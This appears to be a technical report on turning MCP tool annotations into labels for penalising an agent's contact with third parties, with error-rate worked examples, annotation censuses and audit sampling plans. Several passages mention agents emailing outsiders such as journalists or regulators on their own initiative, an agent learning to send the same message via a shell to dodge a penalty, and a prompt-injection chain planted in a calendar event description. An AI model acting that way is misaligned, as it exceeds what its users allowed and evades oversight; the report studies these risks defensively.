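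Both companies make annotations more informative by requiring narrower tools. Anthropic rejects tools that combine safe, read-only requests with unsafe ones, as a general-purpose API tool does when it lets the agent choose between fetching and deleting. OpenAI requires a separate tool for each operation the model can call. An annotation has to cover everything a tool can do, so separating reads from writes allows the reads to be annotated more precisely. But a contact label would need separate tools for emailing colleagues and emailing strangers, which neither company requires.

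### The same tools under each definition

The table below applies the definitions to the six tools from the office log. Under all of them, readOnlyHint is true for web_search and read_mail and false for the other four. This assumes that read_mail doesn't mark messages as read, which would be a small change to the mailbox. The other two fields vary more. Anthropic's column follows its older guide, which is more explicit, and Outreach's follows the reasoning it gives for its own tools.

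| Tool | destructiveHint: specification | destructiveHint: OpenAI | destructiveHint: Anthropic | openWorldHint: specification | openWorldHint: OpenAI | openWorldHint: Outreach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| web_search | no meaning | false | false | true | true | true |
| read_mail | no meaning | false | false | unclear | may be false | true |
| save_draft | false | false | true | unclear | may be false | true |
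| send_email | false | true | true | true | true | true |
| create_event | false | probably true | true | true | true | true |
| run_shell | true | true | true | true | true | true |

The unclear cases arise because the mailbox is a private account on someone else's computers. create_event is "probably true" under OpenAI's rules because it can send an invitation as an indirect side effect, and the guest will have read the invitation even if the agent later cancels the event.

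The log contains 100 calls, 16 of them contacts, and the number of calls each annotation marks depends on the definition used. Under the specification, destructiveHint is true for only the 10 run_shell calls, which include one contact. Under OpenAI's definition, it is true for 40 calls, which include all 16 contacts. Anthropic's older guide adds the 10 saved drafts, for a total of 50. openWorldHint is true for 70 calls if the author uses OpenAI's exemption for the mailbox, and for all 100 under Outreach's reading.

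These differences become a problem when a developer pools tools from several sources to get a more varied training set. Suppose half the practice environments use an email tool annotated according to the specification and half use one annotated according to OpenAI's guidelines. If the penalty depends on destructiveHint, the agent loses points for an unwanted email in only half of them. The agent can tell the two tools apart by their names and descriptions, so it might learn to be careful with one company's email tool rather than not to write to strangers.

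The developer can't correct for this from the tool definitions alone, because they don't record which guidelines the author followed or when. Using only readOnlyHint would avoid most of the disagreement, but a read-only tool can still send data to an outsider, as when an agent opens a web address that contains the user's social security number. And many calls to tools that aren't read-only never reach a third party.

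A safer approach is to write one definition of each field and re-annotate every tool in the pool, keeping the original values and their source for comparison. This takes modestly more work than using the ready-made labels, because someone has to review each tool only once, however many times the agent calls it in training.

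## Turning annotations into a contact label

A label rule is a formula that turns a tool's annotations into a contact label, 1 or 0, for each of its calls. The 100-call office log can show how well such formulas work, once its six tools have annotations:

| Tool | Calls | Contacts | readOnlyHint | openWorldHint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| web_search | 30 | 0 | true | true |
| read_mail | 20 | 0 | true | false |
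| save_draft | 10 | 0 | false | false |
| send_email | 20 | 12 | false | true |
| create_event | 10 | 3 | false | false |
| run_shell | 10 | 1 | missing, so false | missing, so true |

The annotations for read_mail and save_draft treat the mailbox as a bounded private account, which OpenAI's *Build an MCP server* permits. Those for create_event treat the calendar the same way, but the tool emails invitations to guests, so its openWorldHint is wrong. Nobody annotated run_shell, so the defaults apply.

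### Three label rules

Let R stand for readOnlyHint and O for openWorldHint, each 1 if true and 0 if false, and let L be the label. The false-positive rate, α, is the share of non-contact calls that a rule labels as contact. The false-negative rate, β, is the share of contacts that it labels as non-contact. Three simple rules, and a fourth that never labels anything as contact, score as follows:

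| Rule | Formula | Calls labelled as contact | Contacts caught | α | β | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-world | L = O | 60 | 13 of 16 | 56% | 19% | 50% |
| Not read-only | L = 1 − R | 50 | 16 of 16 | 40% | 0% | 66% |
| Combined | L = O × (1 − R) | 30 | 13 of 16 | 20% | 19% | 80% |
| Never contact | L = 0 | 0 | 0 of 16 | 0% | 100% | 84% |

The open-world rule does badly mainly because it labels all 30 web searches as contact. The not-read-only rule avoids that and catches every contact, but it also labels the ten drafts as contact. It misses nothing partly by luck, because this log contains no leaks through read-only tools. If the agent had opened a web address containing the user's social security number, only the open-world rule would have caught it.

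The combined rule is the most accurate of the three, but its 80% accuracy is below the 84% that a developer gets by labelling nothing as contact. Its 17 false positives (17/84 = 20%) are eight emails to colleagues and nine shell commands, and its three misses (3/16 = 19%) are the calendar invitations.

No other formula built from these two fields would beat 84% on this log. Two true-or-false fields sort the tools into four groups, and a formula must give every call in a group the same label. The group with the highest share of contacts, send_email and run_shell, has 13 contacts in 30 calls. That is less than half, so labelling even this group as contact would create more errors than it removes.

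Accuracy is a poor guide to which rule to use, though. If create_event's developer corrects the mistake, the combined rule catches all 16 contacts, but its accuracy falls from 80% to 76% because seven of the ten calendar calls reach no outsider. The developer might make this correction after reading *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum in which a reply explains that openWorldHint concerns effects visible to someone other than the current user.

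A developer who cares more about missed contacts than false alarms can give misses more weight. If each miss counts as five errors, labelling nothing gives a weighted total of 80 errors, compared with 62 for the open-world rule, 34 for the not-read-only rule and 32 for the combined rule (with the original annotations).

The effect of adding destructiveHint to the combined rule depends on which definition send_email's annotation follows. The specification doesn't count emails as destructive, so under its definition the rule labels only the ten shell calls and catches one contact. OpenAI's definition does count them, so adding the hint changes nothing and the rule still catches the same 13 contacts.

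If the rule requires the tool to be *non*-destructive, then under the specification's definition it labels only the 20 emails, catches 12 contacts and reaches 88% accuracy. Under OpenAI's definition, it labels nothing. A rule tuned on one company's tools could easily fail on another's.

People who design their own schemes also disagree about this. Arcade's *Add metadata to your tools*, written for developers on its tool platform, defines a destructive tool as one that can cause irreversible data loss, which sending an email doesn't do. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) groups unconfirmed deletions and unconfirmed sends together as safety violations.

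### The limit on any fixed label for a tool

Better annotations would help, but only up to a point. Suppose a developer ignores the annotations and gives each tool whichever fixed label suits it best. Let w_t be the share of all calls that go to tool t, and p_t the fraction of those calls that are contact. If the developer labels the tool as contact, the label is wrong on 1 − p_t of its calls. If the developer labels it as non-contact, the label is wrong on p_t of them. The better choice is wrong on the smaller of these fractions, so over all tools:

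error rate ≥ Σ w_t × min(p_t, 1 − p_t)

In the office log, three tools never make contact and add nothing to the sum. The other three give:

- send_email: 0.20 × min(0.6, 0.4) = 0.08
- create_event: 0.10 × min(0.3, 0.7) = 0.03
- run_shell: 0.10 × min(0.1, 0.9) = 0.01

The minimum is therefore 12%. The developer reaches it by labelling only send_email as contact, which mislabels eight emails to colleagues, three invitations and one upload. Labelling a random share of a tool's calls as contact can't lower the minimum, because the expected error lies between the errors from labelling all of them and labelling none.

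This limit applies to every annotation that has one value per tool, including any that the protocol adds later. It also applies to labels that a language model assigns after reading each tool's name, description and input schema. More information about a tool can only help the developer choose the better of two fixed labels.

The values of p_t depend on the agent as well as the tool, so they shift during training. If the agent learns to write to outsiders less, and only 4 of its next 20 emails are contact, a label of 1 on send_email is wrong 16 times instead of 8. A developer should re-estimate the limit during training, using calls that people have labelled by hand. Small samples will tend to make the estimate too low. For example, a tool with no contacts in ten sampled calls adds nothing to the estimate, even if one call in twenty would reach an outsider.

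The errors are unavoidable because the recipient is identified in the call's arguments or in data outside the call. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), which grades attacks on agents by the severity of the resulting actions, describes the effects of ten workspace tools that can change something. Four affect only the local workspace, and sharing a file always crosses its boundary. The scope of the other five varies from call to call. Sending an email, creating an event and adding a participant are external only if the arguments name an outsider. Whether rescheduling or cancelling an event is external depends on the existing guest list, which may not be in the arguments, so the grading program has to look up the event and check who is invited.

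*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), an evaluation of agents that use email, calendar and ticket tools, marks third-party contact for each operation rather than for each tool. It records each successful write with its target, the fields it changed and whether it reached a party outside the workspace. Two emails sent through one tool can therefore have different marks.

Splitting the tools can also lower the minimum error. If the developer replaces send_email with one tool for colleagues and one for outsiders, and the server rejects addresses outside each tool's group, then p_t is 0 for the first tool and 1 for the second. The minimum error falls from 12% to 4%. But the agent then practises on tools it may never see after training, when most mail servers will offer it a single tool for all recipients.

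Alternatively, the developer can change what the label measures. In the simulated office and shop of *Small agents should know what their tools do*, a program checks recorded calls against declared effects, without a judge model or human labels. An unconfirmed send counts as a violation whoever receives it, so a fixed declaration is enough to identify the sends. *Small agents should know what their tools do* argues that declarations take little effort to write and that a policy stated in terms of effects can carry over to unfamiliar tools if the model is shown the effects. These are real advantages, but an office assistant trained this way would also have to ask before emailing a colleague, which many users would find tiresome.

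### Shells and other general-purpose tools

A shell adds little to the 12% limit, but it is the hardest tool to label. Labelling all ten run_shell calls as contact gives nine false positives, but the spreadsheet upload, one of only four unauthorised contacts in the log, is missed if none of them are labelled.

Arcade's metadata scheme lists the operations a tool performs, such as creating or deleting a resource, and includes the value OPAQUE for a tool whose effect "depends entirely on runtime inputs". A training pipeline can similarly let a label rule return "unknown" for general-purpose tools and label those calls another way.

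The combined rule does much better when shell calls are excluded. It is right on 79 of the remaining 90 calls (88%), while labelling nothing as contact is right on 75 (83%). No rule that gives each of these five tools a fixed label could make fewer than 11 errors, so the developer needs information about individual calls to improve further.

Checking the input schema for an argument that accepts a free-form command or program code, and reviewing browser-control tools by hand, is a better way to find general-purpose tools than looking for missing annotations. Developers also leave annotations off calculators, and some shells have them.

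Tool calls labeled "unknown" should not be exempt from the penalty for contacting third parties. If the agent loses points for emailing a journalist but never for shell commands, training may teach it to send the same message from the shell. The Model Context Protocol blog post on annotations gives an example of how much a shell can add to an attack. Researchers hid malicious instructions in the description of a Google Calendar event, and the agent received them through a calendar server. The researchers then completed the attack with a local code execution tool, which the post calls the linchpin of the chain.

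The post recommends network controls or sandboxing (running the tool in an isolated environment) to guarantee that data can't leave. A developer could cut the practice shell off from the network and any shared folders, which would make "non-contact" correct for every shell call. But the agent would then get no practice at leaving the network alone when it has access. Keeping a simulated network and recording what leaves the shell would take more work but would probably prepare the agent better for real use.

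### Proposed new annotations

Several people have proposed additions to the four annotations, mostly out of concern about data theft, in which an attacker plants instructions where an agent will read them. The danger arises when an agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally, which the software developer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". An agent that writes to a regulator on its own initiative is a different problem, but both problems depend on what the agent sends to third parties.

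The proposed egressHint comes closest to a contact annotation. In *MCP Tool Annotations*, Dumbris explains that it would mark tools that can send data outside the system, for example by emailing, uploading files or publishing content. Since openWorldHint also covers incoming content, the new field would let a tool's author mark web_search as open-world without suggesting that it sends anything out.

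If tool authors set egressHint correctly on send_email, create_event and run_shell, a rule based on it labels 40 calls in the office log, including all 16 contacts. The not-read-only rule labels 50 calls to catch the same 16, so the new field is a modest improvement. However, the egressHint rule is only 76% accurate, and an author who forgot that the calendar tool sends invitations when setting openWorldHint could forget it again. The hint also shows only that a tool *can* send data out, so the rule mislabels the eight emails to colleagues.

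SEP-1984 (a Specification Enhancement Proposal, the protocol's formal route for changes) proposes a comprehensive set of tool annotations for governance and user experience. Jonathan Hefner, one of the protocol's maintainers, objected to an early draft because he couldn't see how the annotations would change a client's behavior. For a contact label, even a comprehensive set can't bring the error below 12% in this log if the values stay the same for every call to a tool.

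*SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025) proposes annotations that can vary from call to call. Before calling a tool, a client could send the server the tool's name and intended arguments, and the server would return the tool's definition with annotations for that particular operation. For example, a file tool that can delete files must be annotated as destructive, but the server could mark a call that only reads as read-only. The tool's ordinary annotations would still describe the worst case.

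A mail server could similarly return `openWorldHint: false` for an email to a colleague and `true` for one to a client. If the calendar server did the same for invitations and the shell kept its worst-case values, the combined rule would label 25 calls as contacts, including all 16 actual contacts. Its only errors would be the nine harmless shell commands, giving 91% accuracy, compared with at most 88% for fixed labels.

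This result assumes that the servers have a record of who is on the user's side. A mail server built for thousands of companies doesn't have one unless each company supplies a list. A training pipeline that has the list can compare it with the tool call's arguments without waiting for the proposal. The server's answer is more useful when it depends on information only the server has, such as who is already invited to a meeting the agent wants to move. The server would also answer before the call, so a message that later bounces would still count as contact.

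SEP-1913, a proposal on trust and sensitivity, concerns data more than recipients. Sam Morrow of GitHub, who posts as SamMorrowDrums, and Robert Reichel of OpenAI wrote it. It would let a server label a tool's *response* as sensitive, private or possibly malicious, and record where the data came from. Each result of a search could have its own label. The labels would then follow the data through the session. As Dumbris describes the rules, sensitivity can rise during a session but never fall, and a true-or-false label stays true once any source has set it to true.

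Response labels could separate a harmless web search from one that an agent makes after reading a confidential file. But they show only that the agent had private data available, not that it sent any. An office assistant that begins each task by reading the user's mail has private data in the session from then on, so a rule that labels every open-world call in such a session would label nearly every later search. On the log, it could label the same 60 calls as the plain open-world rule.

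A Python reference implementation of SEP-1913, kapil8811's *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, goes somewhat further. It describes fields for input and output destinations and for the severity of outcomes, along with an example clinic server with eight annotated tools. A destination field would be useful for contact labels if the server filled it in for each call. If the field is set once for the whole tool, the most specific accurate value for an email tool would be that its messages may go anywhere.

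None of these proposals is part of the protocol yet:

| Proposal | What its values describe | Can they depend on the recipient? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| egressHint | A tool | No | Idea in a discussion thread from March 2026 |
| SEP-1984 | A tool | No | Draft |
| SEP-1862 | A planned call | Yes | Draft |
| SEP-1913 | Mainly the data in a response | Not directly | Draft |

A draft has a sponsor but must still be reviewed and accepted, and then needs a finished specification text, a reference implementation and a conformance test. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated 20 April 2026, lists the three proposals as drafts and sets up an interest group to consider them together. The group can only recommend changes, and its open questions include whether to allow annotations that vary between calls or appear on responses. The protocol's index of accepted and final proposals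 had entries up to 5 October 2026 and included none of the three drafts.

Three smaller proposals, for the hints unsafeOutputHint, secretHint and trustedHint, still had no sponsor in March 2026. Under the protocol's rules, a proposal goes dormant after 180 days without a sponsor. Developers who want to train an agent now should plan to use the four existing fields.

### Hints and contracts

Annotations leave out much more than the recipient. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, studied what happens when each tool call in a long task works but the overall result is wrong. They identified eight such failures, worked out what a tool would have to offer to prevent each one, and checked whether the existing annotations could express it:

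| Example of the failure | What prevention requires | Can annotations express it? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent retries a payment after losing the confirmation, and pays twice | Recognising repeated attempts at one operation | Only partly, through idempotentHint |
| An agent completes an order although the payment never went through | A reliable report of the outcome, and a way to make several effects succeed together | No |
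| An agent refunds a payment that may never have happened | Settling the outcome before trying to reverse it | No |
| An agent cancels a trip but can't return the plane ticket | Preventing or neutralising leftover effects | No |
| An offer letter goes out before the hire is approved | Previewing or holding an effect before its release | No |
| Invitations name a room that the agent has since given up | Tracking which effects depend on which | No |
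| Two agents publish incompatible changes to one file | Coordinating access to shared resources | No, only that something external is involved |
| A supplier acts on an offer that the agent later withdraws | Controlling whether and when outsiders can observe an effect | No |

The supplier example is the most relevant to contact. The agent can withdraw the offer, but it can't undo whatever the supplier did after reading it. Trofimov and Novikov conclude that the only available protection is to control what outsiders can see before they see it. No current annotation describes such control. openWorldHint can indicate that outsiders may be involved, but not that a message is waiting for approval or that only colleagues can read a document.

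The study concerns reliability and explicitly leaves security and policy violations out of its model, so its results don't measure how well annotations work as contact labels. But they show that the missing information would matter even to a developer with no interest in whistleblowing or data leaks. A company that wants its agents to book travel reliably, for example, needs some of the same facts about who can observe an effect, and when.

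Trofimov and Novikov propose replacing loose hints with contracts that declare reusable guarantees about a tool's behaviour. They want these contracts to distinguish established properties from assumed or unknown ones. Contact labels would benefit from the same distinction. For example, a developer might trust `openWorldHint: false` on a tool whose code a colleague has reviewed, but treat the same value from an unknown author as an assumption to check.

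The protocol's maintainers draw the line slightly differently in the Model Context Protocol post: "Hints inform decisions; contracts enforce them." By that standard, even an accurate declaration is a hint if nothing stops the tool from breaking it. Suppose an email tool is described as writing only to colleagues. That description is a hint if the server accepts any address, because the agent can make it false with one call. If the server rejects addresses outside the company's domain, the limit is a contract, and a label of 0 is always correct as long as no internal address forwards mail to outsiders.

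The maintainers would therefore probably turn down a new "contactHint" meant for training, since its value would depend mainly on its accuracy. A developer who runs both the servers and the training pipeline doesn't need one, though. MCP tools have a `_meta` field for custom data, and the maintainers recommend it for information that matters only when one organisation controls both ends. The server in a practice environment could use `_meta` in each tool result to report whether the call reached an outsider. OpenAI describes `_meta` in results as hidden from the model, so in an application that works this way the agent wouldn't see its own label. The server would set the label based on what it had just done, which makes the label closer to an execution record than to an annotation.

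Contracts and custom fields still need maintenance. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that a tool can gain a new recipient or external action without any change to its interface. For example, an updated calendar server might start copying every event to an outside scheduling company while the tool's name, schema and annotations stay the same. To detect such changes, the survey suggests comparing code changes, developers' specifications and observed network traffic between versions. For a training pipeline, the simplest precaution is to fix each server's version for the whole training run and recheck the labels before updating any server.

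## Measuring how many tools are annotated and how often the declarations are right

Between a quarter and four-fifths of tools in real collections have no annotations, depending on the collection. The accuracy of existing annotations is much less certain. Several studies compare tools' text descriptions with their code, and one partly checks readOnlyHint and destructiveHint, but nobody appears to have published an audit of openWorldHint, the field that matters most for labeling contact with third parties.

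### How many tools have annotations

The largest count comes from Trofimov and Novikov, who started with the official MCP registry, a public list that contained 18,688 distinct servers on 27 July 2026. They left out about half because these had no remote address and could be examined only by installing them. They asked each of the other 9,234 servers for its list of tools, without calling any of the tools. Nearly half failed to connect, but 4,838 returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools.

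Of these tools, 74.0% had at least one of the four annotations and 61.7% had all four. But one publisher, listed as pipeworx-io, supplied 45.0% of the tools and set all four annotations on every one. Among the other publishers' tools, 52.8% had at least one annotation and 30.3% had all four.

The publisher's annotations are also repetitive. One combination of values (read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world) covers 39.9% of all tools in the census but only 7.3% of the tools from other publishers, which implies that about 80% of the publisher's tools have it. A developer who picked training tools at random from this census would get nearly half of them from this publisher, most with identical annotations.

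The destructiveHint field appears on 65.8% of tools, but mostly on read-only ones, where it has no meaning. Only 12.9% of tools have a meaningful destructiveHint, and 3.1% have one that marks them as destructive.

*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) covers servers that users install on their own computers. The census had left out most of these servers. In August 2026 the registry listed 7,258 active servers of this kind on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. Afsar drew 400 of them at random and tried to start each one once, without supplying passwords or making repairs. The 195 servers that started offered 2,766 tools, 58.8% of which had no annotations.

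Afsar had earlier tested a hand-picked set of 24 reference and popular servers with the same software. Sixteen of them started, and 41.5% of their tools had no annotations. Afsar attributes this result to the many reference servers in hand-picked sets, because their developers tend to annotate tools. Popularity alone doesn't guarantee annotations. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examined 100 servers from the code-sharing site GitHub, ranked by number of stars from users, and found annotations on only 325 of their 1,856 tools.

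| Collection | Tools | Tools with no annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Remote servers in the official registry | 98,291 | 26.0% |
| The same, without the largest publisher | 54,064 | 47.2% |
| Random draw of npm servers | 2,766 | 58.8% |
| Hand-picked reference and popular servers | about 200 | 41.5% |
| GitHub servers ranked by stars | 1,856 | 82.5% |

Some of the variation probably reflects real differences between the collections. For example, OpenAI's review requirements include annotations for remote servers, while anyone can publish a package on npm without review.

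Chance may also account for some of it, because authors tend to annotate either a whole server or none of it. Of the 194 servers in Afsar's draw that offered any tools, 72 had annotations on every tool and 122 had none, though an earlier run had found four servers with partial annotations. The 2,766 tools in the draw therefore reflect 194 more or less independent decisions. The largest server had 300 tools, so its author alone could have moved the 58.8% figure by 11 points. Of the servers, 63% had no annotations, with a margin of error of about 7 points. The 41.5% figure is even less certain because it comes from 16 servers.

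### How missing annotations affect the label

The defaults are cautious, so the open-world, not-read-only and combined rules all label every call to an unannotated tool as contact, even if the tool only adds numbers.

The effect on the false-positive rate is easy to calculate. Let u be the share of non-contact calls that go to unannotated tools, and α_a the false-positive rate on annotated tools. Then:

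α = u + (1 − u) × α_a

In the office log, the combined rule wrongly labels 8 of the 75 non-contact calls to annotated tools as contact, so α_a is 11%. Only the shell lacks annotations, and it receives 9 of the 84 non-contact calls, so u is also 11%. The rule labels every shell call as contact, which raises α to 20% but lowers the false-negative rate. It misses 3 of the 15 contacts made through annotated tools, or 20%, but can't miss any made through the shell.

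Suppose an agent used a larger set of tools on which the combined rule did equally well wherever annotations existed, and suppose that unannotated tools received the same share of its calls as of the collection:

| Tools with no annotations | False-positive rate (α) | False-negative rate (β) |
|---|---|---|
| 26.0% (full census) | 34% | 15% |
| 47.2% (census without the largest publisher) | 53% | 11% |
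| 58.8% (random draw) | 63% | 8% |
| 82.5% (servers ranked by stars) | 84% | 4% |

When few tools are annotated, the rule comes close to labeling every call as contact, and a penalty based on it would mostly teach the agent to make fewer calls. A developer who looked only at missed contacts would wrongly conclude that sparse annotation improves the rule, because the rule misses fewer contacts when it labels more calls as contact.

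Leaving out the unannotated tools would fix this, but in a collection like Afsar's it would mean discarding 63% of the servers. Annotating them by hand is often practical, since the median server there had only eight tools. With either choice, the share of *calls* that go to unannotated tools matters more than the share of tools that are unannotated, and the developer can measure it only from the agent's own logs.

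### Whether text descriptions match the code

The person who sets a tool's annotations usually writes its description too, so errors in descriptions give a rough idea of how careful tool authors are. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built DCIChecker, a program to find such errors, and ran it on 2,214 servers written in Python.

For each tool, DCIChecker collects the name, input schema and text description. It also collects the function that runs when an agent calls the tool, any helper functions in the same project up to three levels deep, and a list of sensitive operations such as network requests. It then prompts a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, twice with all of this, once to judge whether the description is consistent with the code and once to judge whether it is inconsistent. If the answers differ, the model gets another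 prompt with both sets of reasons and gives a final verdict.

Asking both ways makes a large difference. The researchers labelled 400 real tools by hand and found 197 with inconsistent descriptions. The first prompt alone caught only 47% of these. The second caught all of them, but 21% of the tools it flagged had consistent descriptions. The full procedure caught 97.5% of the inconsistent tools (recall), and 96.0% of the tools it flagged were inconsistent (precision).

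Among the 17,030 tools that had usable descriptions, DCIChecker flagged 1,907, or 11.2%. The true share is probably a little higher, because the 97.5% recall doesn't carry over to the full collection. The hand-labelled sample contained 200 tools that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 that it had passed, whereas it passed almost nine in ten tools overall. The researchers found 8 false alarms among the flagged tools and 5 misses among the passed ones. If f is the share of tools flagged, ρ the precision and m the share of passed tools that are really inconsistent, then:

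true share = f × ρ + (1 − f) × m = 0.112 × 0.96 + 0.888 × 0.025 ≈ 13%

On this estimate, DCIChecker caught about 83% of the inconsistent tools in the full collection. The estimate depends on a count of only five misses, so the figure could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 92%.

Most of the inconsistencies have little to do with contact. The most common type, at 35.4% of cases, was a description that included something the code couldn't do. Undeclared side effects made up 24.8% of cases, or about 2.8% of the audited tools. This category also includes heavy use of computing resources and changes to stored data, so undisclosed transmission of data to outsiders is presumably rarer. The share of tools with undisclosed transmission could still exceed 2.8%, because the percentages count each tool under one main type and a tool can have several problems. For example, Shi and colleagues found a tool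 that was described as converting a *local* PDF file to text but uploaded the file to an external service, and they classified it as both overclaiming and leaking data. If the tool's developer had also set `openWorldHint: false` to match the description, the open-world and combined rules would have labelled every upload as non-contact.

DCIChecker compares tools' text descriptions, not their annotations, with their code, so its results don't measure how often the annotations are wrong. A calendar tool might be correctly described as emailing the guests and still have the wrong openWorldHint. One real tool had the description "Process some data", which is useless to a model, but the tool's annotations could still be correct.

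The same limit applies to *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which examined the descriptions of 10,831 servers for problems. It counted 773 cases of missing side effects and 931 of undeclared behaviour. GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, identified the problems by comparing descriptions with code.

### A partial check of the hints

The closest thing to an audit of the hints is a by-product of *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how often a person gets the chance to stop a destructive tool call. The researchers sampled 1,000 code repositories from the official registry and used a program to flag tools that might be destructive, including those that send messages. Two language models from different companies then read the code of 366 flagged tools, and a third settled their disagreements. The models judged 269 of the tools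 destructive.

The researchers paired these tools with 41 popular applications and software kits for building agents, and calculated what would happen if every application asked for the user's approval before each call unless the tool's annotations marked it as read-only or non-destructive. In 5.4% of the pairs, weighted to represent the registry, a destructive tool would still run without approval, because its author had declared it safe and the server didn't ask for approval either. The figure rose to at least 10.6% when they added destructive tools that their program had failed to flag.

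These figures are probably the best available evidence on false hints, but they don't directly give an error rate. The calculation includes unannotated tools, which have no declaration that could be false, so the rate among annotated destructive tools must be higher. But some of the declarations may be correct under the specification, which doesn't count a message as destructive if it only adds something. The language models also overcounted destructive tools somewhat. Two people checked 60 of the tools and were sure whether 56 of them were destructive. They disagreed with the models on five, all of which the models had classified as destructive because of an action the people considered reversible or harmless.

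Yao and colleagues didn't check openWorldHint against the code. Until someone does, 10% is a reasonable error rate to assume for it when planning an audit, though the real rate could easily be 5% or 20%.

### How far to trust automated scanners

Scanners built by security companies and researchers to find dangerous MCP servers automatically have given discouraging results so far, although running one over every tool would be convenient. Chen, An and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking MCP Security*, assembled 64,611 servers and got more than 37,000 of them running for testing. Existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky, but fewer than half of the alerts in a sample the researchers checked by hand were real. Different scanners also gave clearly inconsistent results.

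*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) found much the same with a purpose-built scanner that searches code for suspicious patterns. Of 294 alerts that Kraishan checked by hand, 56% were correct. The rate was 93% for software dependencies with no fixed version, which a scanner can spot in a single line. It was 17% for command injection, where a scanner has to trace whether text from outside ends up as a command. Contact is more like command injection, because a network request is easy to find in code but its recipient often depends on a value from somewhere else.

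Kraishan used the hand-checked alerts to correct the scanner's totals, multiplying the count for each type of problem by that type's precision. This lowered the estimated share of servers with a serious problem from 11.1% to about 7.6%. A developer can correct automated contact labels in the same way, but should also check some tools that the scanner passed, as the formula for DCIChecker requires.

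A second model can remove many false alarms, particularly if it comes from another company. In Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, an agent running on Google's Gemini flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities in MCP servers. Another agent on the same model removed the obvious hallucinations, which left just over 15,000. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then reviewed a random sample of 2,287 and kept only 438, or 19%. The two reviews aren't quite comparable, since Gemini's task was easier, but a developer who relied on Gemini alone would have kept thousands of doubtful findings.

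Scanners also miss most inaccurate descriptions, which they weren't built to find. When Shi and colleagues ran four scanners on the 197 inconsistent tools, the best flagged 50 and the worst flagged 5.

### How to audit the annotations

A developer whose practice environment has a few dozen tools should check all of them. Sampling makes sense only for a collection of hundreds or thousands.

For each tool, the reviewers should record whether its annotations are true under the developer's chosen definitions and whether any call to it could make contact under the label's definition. The answers can differ, as with a web search tool that is correctly marked open-world but has no practical way to deliver a message.

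It is best to sample separately from each pattern of annotations. In a simple random sample, read-only tools would probably crowd out those with `openWorldHint: false`, where an error matters most because it hides real contact. Suppose a developer has 5,000 annotated tools and checks 128 from each of three groups, with these invented results:

| Annotations | Share of collection | Tools checked | Wrong | Error rate |
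|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-world and read-only | 60% | 128 | 8 | 6% |
| Open-world and not read-only | 25% | 128 | 4 | 3% |
| Closed | 15% | 128 | 32 | 25% |

The overall error rate is 8.3%, with a margin of error of about 3 points, when each group is weighted by its share of the collection. The unweighted rate of 44 out of 384, or 11%, is too high because the sample contains too many closed tools. The separate rates are more useful than the overall rate. In this example, a developer could trust most open-world annotations but would want to recheck every tool declared closed.

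Reviewers should start with the code, following each tool from its main function through its helpers to every point where data leaves the program, and noting whether the destination is fixed or comes from the call's arguments. Three levels of helpers are usually enough, since Shi and colleagues found that about 85% of tools went no deeper than two. Searching for email functions is not enough. Of the 7,562 sensitive operations that DCIChecker listed, 3,606 were network requests and only 4 used Python's standard email library, so a tool that sends email probably does so through an ordinary web request to a mail service.

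The next step is to run the tools in a sandbox with a simulated network and invented accounts, and to log what they send. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes a system that compares tools' descriptions with their observed effects in this way and records mismatches such as undeclared network communication. If a tool sends a message to an outsider's address, a declaration of `openWorldHint: false` is wrong. If it sends none, the declaration may still be wrong, because the tool might send something only when it receives certain arguments. The reviewers should use what they learned from the code to choose arguments that might trigger a message, such as a calendar event with an outside guest.

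Many servers won't run. In Afsar's sample, 37.5% failed to start and another 13.3% needed credentials. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026), which describes a sandbox for MCP tools, attributes most of its incomplete scans to problems such as failed builds, missing credentials and timeouts. If reviewers drop these servers, their error rate will cover only servers that start easily, so it is better to keep them in their sample and judge them from the code alone. The code of remote servers is often private, so a test account may be the only way to check them.

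Two people should label each tool separately, without seeing its annotations, and a third should settle disagreements. If the collection is too large for that, language models can do most of the labelling while people check a sample, as Yao and colleagues did. Their models agreed 89% of the time on whether a tool was destructive (κ = 0.70). The researchers also tested the models on cases with known answers, which they made by editing the confirmation code or annotations of 20 real tools and writing 30 small servers from scratch. Both models classified every case correctly. A contact audit could run the same kind of test by adding a hidden notification to a few harmless tools.

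### How many tools to check

For a simple random sample, the number of tools needed is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected error rate, d is the margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. With an expected error rate of 10% and a margin of 3 points, n is 384. Halving the margin would require four times as many tools.

This assumes that the tools are independent, but errors cluster by server. In Shi and colleagues' data, 8.3% of the servers accounted for 60.3% of the inconsistent tools. An author who misunderstands openWorldHint will probably get it wrong on every tool, so checking the whole server reveals little more than checking one or two of its tools. The usual correction is to multiply n by the design effect:

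D = 1 + (k − 1) × r

Here k is the number of tools checked per server, and r measures how similar errors are within a server, from 0 (no more alike than on different servers) to 1 (all right or all wrong together). Nobody has measured r for annotations, so it is sensible to try several values:

| Tools checked per server | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 384 | 384 | 384 |
| 2 | 420 | 500 | 580 |
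| 4 | 500 | 730 | 960 |
| 8 | 650 | 1,190 | 1,730 |

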